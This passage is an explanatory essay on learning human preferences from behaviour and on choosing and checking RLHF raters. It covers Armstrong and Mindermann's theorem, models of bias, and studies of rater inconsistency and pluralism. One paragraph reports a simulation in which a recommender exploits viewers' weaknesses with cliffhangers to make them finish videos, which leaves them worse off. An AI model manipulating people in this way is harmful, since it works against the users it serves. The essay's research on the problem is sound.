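They then describe an imaginary world with three states, which we can call home, a queue and a beach. Home is worth 0, the queue −1 and the beach 20. The only way to the beach is through the queue, and after each visit the person must spend a long time at home. She sensibly joins the queue whenever she can. A standard method that learns from her choices between single steps gives the queue a high reward, because it leads to the beach. A machine that maximises this learned reward stays in the queue for ever, which is the worst possible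 result for her. She made no mistake, but the method wrongly treated each step as if she had chosen it for its own sake.

### Noisy rationality

Most people are not perfect experts, so researchers usually allow for random error. In the noisy-rational model, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is the option's reward and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more often she takes the best option. With two options, the model gives:

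log(*P*₁/*P*₂) = β(*R*₁ − *R*₂)

Suppose Ana drinks coffee on 73 per cent of mornings and tea on the other 27 per cent. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β multiplied by the reward gap must be about 1. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this, including:

| β | Reward of coffee minus reward of tea | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana prefers coffee and often fails to choose it |
| 2 | 0.5 | She prefers coffee by half as much and chooses more reliably |
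| −1 | −1 | She prefers tea but tends to choose what she likes less |

Watching Ana for more mornings would give a more exact percentage, but it would not separate β from the gap. Watching her make other choices helps only a little. If she also takes coffee over juice 88 per cent of the time, and β is the same for both choices, then the gap between coffee and juice is twice the gap between coffee and tea. This is true in all three rows, so the observer still can't tell whether Ana likes coffee most or least. Researchers settle this by assuming β is positive.

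They also disagree about what the noise is. Economists generally use the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person is responding to things the observer cannot see. Ana may drink tea on exactly the mornings when her stomach hurts, in which case she makes the best choice every day. The percentages are the same either way, so they can't show whether the 27 per cent are errors.

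Random error also describes many real mistakes poorly, because people tend to repeat them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-rational model may predict this person's smoking very well and infer that he wants to smoke. More data would only strengthen that inference.

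### Any reward fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows nothing about how well a person chooses. They describe the person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the process, good or bad, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). To make her task as easy as possible, they suppose that she already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further experiments would teach her nothing. She only has to split the behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

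Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

Suppose that Ana drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. On Friday afternoons, however, a colleague hands her a coffee, and she drinks it and sleeps badly. Here are five explanations:

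| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Coffee and a good night's sleep | Sensibly, except that she forgets about sleep on Fridays |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| Fully rational | To drink exactly what she does drink on each occasion | By always taking the option with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | Not to drink what she does drink on each occasion | By always taking the option with the lowest reward |
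| Reasonable, reversed | No coffee and a bad night's sleep | By reversing her wants, then choosing as in the first row |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth rows degenerate pairs. In the fourth, Ana perfectly pursues the opposite of what she wants. The fifth row shows that an observer can reverse both the planner and the reward function in any explanation, including the reasonable one. The reversed planner, −*p*, reverses the reward function it is given and then plans as *p* would. Given −*R*, it therefore plans for *R* and produces the original behaviour.

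All five explanations predict the same drinks every day, but they would lead a helpful machine to act very differently. Under the first, it might remind Ana on Fridays that coffee keeps her awake. Under the third, it would make sure she got her Friday coffee, and under the fifth, it would try to ruin her sleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound, taken from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues, on how badly such a machine might do. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result for a given reward function. If the largest regret any policy could have on any reward function is 100 points, then every policy has a regret of at least 50 on some reward function. An observer who can't rule out any reward function therefore can't find a policy that is guaranteed to have a regret below 50.

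### Why simplicity does not settle it

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists generally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might hope that the reasonable explanation of Ana's behaviour is simpler than the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

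1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which yields the behaviour.
3. Add a few more instructions that turn the behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, for example, the planner simply repeats the behaviour, and every reward is 0.

If the shortest program has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, each degenerate pair needs at most 10,100 bits, which puts it among the simplest explanations. By a similar argument, reversing the reasonable explanation makes it at most slightly longer.

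This proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the extra instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation was a single character and all others were extremely long, but only if she already knew the reasonable explanation. The proof also doesn't establish how much a slight difference in complexity matters. Under the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits would make one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. However, there is little reason to expect such differences to favour the truth, since a search for the lowest reward is as easy to program as a search for the highest.

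Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons. A full account of someone's mistakes has to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so any particular account contains information about whoever wrote it as well as about the behaviour. Finally, thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and haven't found one.

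A NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that an earlier version relied on this claim without justifying it and put no limit on the length of the extra instructions. The reviewer found the authors' reply to the first objection convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the result about regret and thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

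Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the original. A fairly weak premise would exclude both the reversed explanation and the fully anti-rational Ana, namely that people usually get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random. But it wouldn't exclude the fully rational Ana, who wants her bad night's sleep on Fridays. To exclude her, an observer has to say which of Ana's choices are mistakes.

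One objection is that the same argument would also apply to physics. Physicists have to divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they seem to manage with the help of Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about the theorem, suggests that preferences are different because a machine will try to satisfy them. If a theory said that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could distinguish it from Einstein's, and an engineer could use either one equally well. Two theories of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them affects what the machine tries to do.

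A commenter on the essay gives two examples. One machine might infer that people who drink coffee every day don't really want it and are making a mistake. People who try heroin then behave as if they want it, so another machine might infer that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Each inference relies on a different view of what counts as irrational, and the behaviour is consistent with both.

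### How people read one another

People often work out what others want, and often agree about it. If Ana's colleague learned how badly she sleeps on Fridays, he would probably stop bringing her coffee, because he would assume that she dislikes lying awake. This suggests that the problem can be solved.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make these judgements, but reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, meaning premises about what counts as a mistake or a plausible value. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples, including that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter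 more than tastes in food. They conclude that a machine cannot learn values from behaviour without supervision, and that normative assumptions have to act as its labelled examples.

These examples are of different kinds. A scientist might hope to answer the psychological question of whether red faces go with anger, but whether moral values should override tastes is a question about what matters. Calling both "normative" makes the gap between behaviour and values look more purely ethical than it is. But the scientist would need some way to recognise anger, and if she relied on people's reports of their feelings, she would be assuming those reports were correct.

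For the same reason, asking Ana what she wants does not get round the theorem. Her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes her act against her wants would also make her misreport them. Nobody seriously believes Ana is like this, but the observer has to assume that she isn't, rather than infer it from her behaviour.

People can also share an assumption that is false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians differed systematically in how they explained the same behaviour. A machine that learned its normative assumptions from one of these groups might label different choices as mistakes than the other group would.

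### Looking inside the chooser

The theorem concerns an observer who can see what a person does but not how she decides to do it. An observer with white-box access, who could also see how she decides, might be able to tell the explanations apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds three kings and two tens, counting the cards on the table, and only a player with four tens could beat her. Bob has been playing as if he has them. Alice can fold or pay to see his cards, and she pays. She may want money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be convinced by his confidence that he will. In this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites.

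If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell what she wants from her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and pays if it is above half, which suggests that she wants money. Another estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and pays if it is *below* half, which suggests that she wants Bob to win. But this inference works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no named variables.

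The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a rule for turning a snapshot of the brain into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on exactly this question was coming.

The theorem applies only to observers who have nothing but behaviour to go on, so it does not rule out learning preferences from the brain. Knowledge of the brain would probably exclude some explanations. If Ana's brain contained no process that turned wants into their opposites, for example, the reversed explanation would look far-fetched. But for the smoker who wishes to quit, a perfect model of his brain would presumably contain both the craving and the wish, and show how the craving usually overrides the wish. An observer would still have to decide whether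 the craving was part of what he wanted or part of what stopped him from getting it. If his brain contains nothing that resembles a single reward function, there may be no correct answer.

### Modelling particular mistakes

Researchers who want to make progress have to choose some assumptions. Evans and colleagues allow for two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and impatience. They describe impatience by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15. From where she sets out, the doughnut shop is three minutes away, and the café is a minute further on:

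| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/5 = 3 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

Alice sets out for the café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating a doughnut. Someone with the same tastes who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop. A detour can therefore be evidence of temptation, but it can also mean that the person was heading for another restaurant without knowing it was closed.

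Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that allows only for random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. They also showed trips like Alice's to human participants, who rated temptation as the best explanation.

The inference depends on assuming that impatience is a bias and not part of what Alice wants. An observer who thought she valued a treat now more than a better meal later would draw the opposite conclusion from the same trips. The human participants' agreement with the model doesn't settle this, because they may agree only because they make the same assumption. And 0.59 is not much better than even odds, so three trips leave a lot of doubt.

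Listing mistakes in advance works only if the list is complete, so Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn both the planner and the reward from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. It assumes either that the person is close to noisily rational, which makes the perverse planners unlikely starting points for an explanation, or that the machine can first study her on tasks where somebody has told it the reward. Studying her on such tasks is a sensible way to learn how she makes mistakes, but whoever supplies the rewards must already know what she wants there, and her mistakes on those tasks must resemble her mistakes elsewhere.

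People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who treated every choice as an expert's would misread the early ones. The paper instead assumes that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. For example, she might lose 10 points over her first 100 evenings but only 100 over her first 10,000.

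On this assumption, an observer can do well by predicting that the best option is whatever the viewer chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't reliably learn much more. If the viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she likes comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the viewer stays noisily rational and that her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Since she never entirely stops watching comedies, the observer can work out the size of the gap from how often she watches them. This requires knowing β, which the observer could not infer from Ana's coffee choices and has to assume here.

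Both versions assume that people's choices improve with experience. This is plausible for films, because viewers soon notice when they are bored. It is less plausible for cigarettes or a social media feed that is hard to stop scrolling, where someone may settle into a habit she would be better off without.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who know what they want but don't look closely enough. Suppose that half of customers choose one travel insurance policy and half choose another. The policies may be about equally good, or one may be much worse because of a clause that hardly anybody reads. The noisy-rational model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, attention takes the place of β and can differ from one comparison to the next:

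log(*P*₁/*P*₂) = η + β(*R*₁ − *R*₂)

Here η stands for any tendency to favour an option regardless of its merits, such as picking the first one on the page. If η and β are unknown and can vary freely, any reward function can fit the choices, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Varying attention can mislead even when most people choose correctly every time. In an example based on Xing's, three policies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and η is zero:

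| Comparison | True gap | Attention (β) | β × gap | Share choosing the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B or C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority prefers A to both others. But the standard method assumes that β is the same throughout and has to give each policy a single score. With equal numbers of each comparison, that score depends roughly on the sum of a policy's advantages over the other two. The sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for A and −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 for B. The method therefore ranks B first, because B's superiority to C is easy to see.

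Xing suggests collecting other evidence, such as how long people take to decide. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore contained information about the size of the difference, which single choices hardly revealed. Some people were six times as sensitive to the difference as others, so it was badly wrong to assume a constant β.

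However, while anyone can see the angle of a bar, a customer may never notice the clause in her insurance policy and still decide quickly and confidently. Her response time would then not reveal that she had missed something. Xing's model also assumes a "deliberative reward", the judgement a person would reach after taking in everything relevant under the intended standard. As with Harsanyi's true preferences, someone has to decide what is relevant, and here whoever collects the comparisons also chooses the standard.

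Better models of human error can also be dangerous, because a machine that knows people's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service in which viewers respond both to what they enjoy and to tricks such as cliffhangers. When a system that knew everything about its viewers tried to get them to finish each video, they did so about 77 per cent of the time. This left them at about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. When a system chose the videos viewers would enjoy most, they finished only 46 per cent of them but ended up at about +3.

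The size of the harm depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose, and they assumed that the tricks were worth nothing to viewers. They still have a reasonable case for teaching machines people's values directly, before teaching them people's mistakes. But a machine that learns values from behaviour needs to know about the mistakes to correct for them.

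## The people who rate language-model answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models pay raters to compare answers to questions that other people asked, then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Unlike someone buying her own travel insurance, a rater may never use the finished model, so her choices matter mainly as a guide to what other people should get. Developers therefore have to decide who is fit to choose for everyone else.

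### How ratings become a reward

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Raters write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer.
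3. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

The reward model gives each answer a single score. Developers usually fit these scores with the noisy-rational model, so the gap between two scores depends on how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose that 73 per cent of ratings favour a blunt answer over a tactful one. Every rater might lean towards bluntness but waver, or 73 raters in 100 might firmly want bluntness while the other 27 firmly want tact. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases. Treating the minority of ratings as noise makes sense if the raters are wavering, but it ignores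 a real difference in values if they firmly disagree.

### How developers select raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Most of the prompts were in English, so most people in the world could not have done the work.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the screening test that candidates then took. They ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also scored the candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts. Candidates said how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. As a rough rule, the researchers rejected people who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

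A cutoff like this can't distinguish a careless candidate from one with different values. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 70 with clear answers and 30 on which thoughtful people divide. A candidate who gets every clear question right but disagrees with the researchers on the other 30 scores 70 and risks rejection. Another who shares all the researchers' opinions but makes 20 careless mistakes scores 80 and passes.

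Instructions also affect whose standard the raters apply. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and researchers settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Without that help, a rater would have to guess whether "harmless" meant in her own opinion, the company's or the public's. Coyne contrasts this with a team at DeepMind, which asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

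Once the work is under way, developers can check the ratings and drop people whose ratings look wrong. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard checks: whether raters agree with one another and whether they agree with experts. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), some teams also promote the best performers, such as those with high agreement, to "super raters". Coyne reports that Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in 2022. They let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. This avoids imposing the researchers' opinions, but someone who writes sophisticated dialogue isn't necessarily a good judge of harm.

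*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier study in the same line of work as InstructGPT, explains why such checks are difficult. Many comparisons have no clearly correct choice, particularly when the two answers are similar, so low agreement doesn't show who is making mistakes. The study also warns against asking the people whose ratings trained a model to evaluate it. Their approval shows that the model has learned to please them, which may not be what its developers care about.

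OpenAI began to address this worry with InstructGPT. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters did. Ouyang and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

The OpenAI researchers say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Because they claim only this, hiring raters who agree with them is not circular, though it would be if OpenAI cited the raters' approval as evidence that people in general share its idea of a good answer.

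### Three jobs a rater might have

Whether OpenAI was right to screen for agreement depends on what it wanted its raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* as representatives of the public, in which case their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct by some independent standard.

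Each role requires a different kind of good rater:

| Role | A good rater | Should raters agree with one another? | Should they agree with the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Can predict what the designers would say | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Knows the subject | Yes | Only where the developer knows the answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | Belongs to a representative sample, or knows the community well | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
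| Authority | Belongs to a random and representative group | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

If ten pharmacists independently name the same safe dose of a drug, that is a good sign they are right, but ten raters may agree that a song lyric is offensive because the developer recruited similar people. If a town splits 60 to 40 over the lyric, a good sample of raters should split about the same way. A developer who removed the 40 per cent as outliers would raise the agreement rate but lose the information she hired the raters to provide.

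Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension, because its researchers say they are aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked candidate raters how well they could recognise sensitive speech about various groups, which makes more sense if raters know something the researchers don't. Coyne thinks mixtures like this can undermine a project, since raters cannot both copy the designers and correct them. The combination can work if the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community's opinion, but then they should choose raters who know about those things.

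He recommends using different raters and procedures for different questions. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal, so raters can extend its judgement. People who know about medicine should judge whether the chatbot gives the right dose of a drug. Whether a lyric is offensive depends on community standards. For politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election, he favours giving authority over the decision to representatives of the public.

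The last proposal is the hardest to carry out. People who sign up for paid rating work are not a random sample of the public, and a company that writes the questions and can ignore the answers has given up little power. Coyne answers a similar objection by pointing out that governments create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them. This shows that a company could give raters real authority, but it would have to commit in advance to following their verdict, or it would only be polling them. Coyne also warns that a company might call its raters independent while selecting them for agreement with its own staff. It could then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who never had a real say.

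### Raters who contradict themselves

All three roles assume that a rating expresses some judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They searched two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' answers. In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of users' English prompts, rather than a model's answers, from 0 to 100.

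Ghafouri and colleagues first used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37 per cent.

They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello" and scored its friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers call such a rating a non-attitude, in which the person has no real opinion but gives a number because the task requires one. They put 25 of the 44 cases in this category.

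They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The refusal could seem balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like carelessness, including a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. The last case was a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

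These labels are the researchers' interpretations. A person who gives a greeting a score of 10 may have no view about greetings, or she may be comparing it with a better reply on the same screen. In the second case, she may be applying the same standards to a different set of options. Since the researchers looked only at contradictory scores, their figures can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

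PluriHarms tested whether wording affected people's judgements, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. It found that 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of the prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits, and one rater gave one of them 100 and the other 0.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may not have agreed. On average, raters gave the first reactor prompt 80 and the second 65, perhaps because the second asked for maximum power output and so sounded more like an engineer's question. A 15-point difference could therefore be a reasonable response to the wording, but a 100-point difference is much harder to justify.

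### Removing the inconsistent raters

To find out how inconsistency affects verdicts about harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure on PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. Then, for each rater and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they calculated:

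inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 0 means she gives similar ratings to all the prompts on a theme, and a ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as in a random set.

The researchers split the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, using 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They did this with all the raters, then with each half separately.

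They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent.

In the detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.19 points more harmful on average, on the 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract also presents this gap as the change in mean ratings from filtering, but if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

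Ghafouri and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the same number of raters at random. Any change in the group can reverse a close verdict. For example, if 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, removing 50 raters at random has more than a one-in-four chance of leaving a majority who call it harmless. Some of the 17 reversals may therefore be due to chance rather than consistency, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

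The gap may instead come partly from how the researchers measured inconsistency. Imagine that Nadia and Oscar each rate six prompts about weapons and six about privacy, and that half the prompts on each theme are mild and half are dangerous:

| Prompts | Nadia's ratings | Oscar's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, mild | 10 | 90 |
| Weapons, dangerous | 90 | 90 |
| Privacy, mild | 10 | 10 |
| Privacy, dangerous | 90 | 10 |
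| Inconsistency ratio | About 1 | 0 |

By this measure, Oscar is perfectly consistent and Nadia is no better than random, even though only Nadia considers how dangerous each prompt is. A rater who gives the maximum rating to everything on an alarming theme will look both strict and consistent, so the link between strictness and consistency may partly result from the formula. Selecting raters this way is also nearly circular, because the researchers use the same harm ratings to decide which raters to keep and to calculate the average they report.

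The filter does not seem to single out any demographic group. Age, sex, ethnicity, politics and the other traits the researchers tested barely predicted who was inconsistent. But the filter removes many of the more lenient raters, so a developer who uses it is likely to end up with a stricter model.

### Consistency as a standard

The case for checking consistency doesn't depend on that experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a response must be a preference before anyone can sensibly decide how to count it. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. If a rater has no opinion about a greeting, including her score doesn't make the average more accurate, and a developer who preserves that score as a "minority view" is preserving a number the rater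 made up.

This argument strongly supports checking whether raters have opinions, but only weakly supports treating consistent raters as good ones. A rater who dislikes a regional dialect and marks down every answer written in it will pass any test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a rater can consistently apply an odd interpretation of "helpful".

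Even as a necessary condition, consistency is too demanding for hard cases. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father will survive his cancer, and a rater must choose between a frank answer and a gentle one. The rater might choose the frank answer on Monday and the gentle one on Thursday because she cares about both honesty and kindness. Her ratings conflict, but she has thought about the question more carefully than someone who always picks the shorter answer. Economists who rely on consistent choosers have a similar problem, because people who waver may want different things from people who don't.

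Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this. They say a person who prefers one answer 75 per cent of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from, and they recommend treating constructed preferences with caution rather than automatically excluding them. Their filtering experiment could not make this distinction, because it removed whole raters based on a single measure. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

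Some of their practical suggestions are less drastic. One is for developers to let raters answer "unsure", so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. Another is to ask each rater to score a few items twice, which they estimate would add about $250 to a $5,000 job. An observer could then ask the rater with the frank and gentle answers why she changed her mind, and learn more from her reasons than from either score.

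### More than one acceptable answer

Raters who have to pick a winner may also appear to disagree about answers they all find acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One answer might give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater might accept either date, but a procedure that keeps only the most popular answer will lose one.

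Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people saw three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the answers each won approval from at least two raters. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for approved answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

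The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because the raters approved most of the answers they judged (625 of 963, or about 65 per cent). If each rater had approved answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won at least two of three votes about 72 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of prompts would then have had two or more such answers, which is almost exactly the observed figure. Under a stricter rule that requires all three raters to approve, 21.5 per cent of prompts had two or more approved answers, compared with about 18 per cent expected by chance.

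The raters' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, some valued practical advice about office life and others an explanation of what the language means to national identity. These are understandable reasons for accepting different answers, and a third person could accept both.

Still, someone who finds two answers acceptable may think one is clearly better, and RLHF is usually meant to find the better one. A reward model also scores every answer, so the losing answer may score almost as highly as the winner. The greater danger is that a developer will treat a narrow win as proof that the losing answer was wrong.

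### Different raters, different models

The choice of raters can change how a model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, three people rated each answer, and raters gave different scores in 85 per cent of cases. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives found the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters found them more emotionally aware than White raters did.

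The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters'.

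These differences most likely come from the raters themselves, because all of them judged answers from the same collection and each group supplied as many ratings as the group it was compared with. But the results don't show that women, liberals or White people are better raters. Saying that one model did better on toxicity requires a way to measure toxicity, and the men and women disagreed about how to measure it.

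Raters in the same group also disagree with each other, so there is no single group view for a model to learn. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity among raters in the same group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women therefore still has to decide how to handle disagreements within each group.

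Training a model on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training it on the majority's verdict. This suggests that developers lose useful information when they treat minority ratings as noise. However, keeping every rating also gives the model roughly three times as many to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement.
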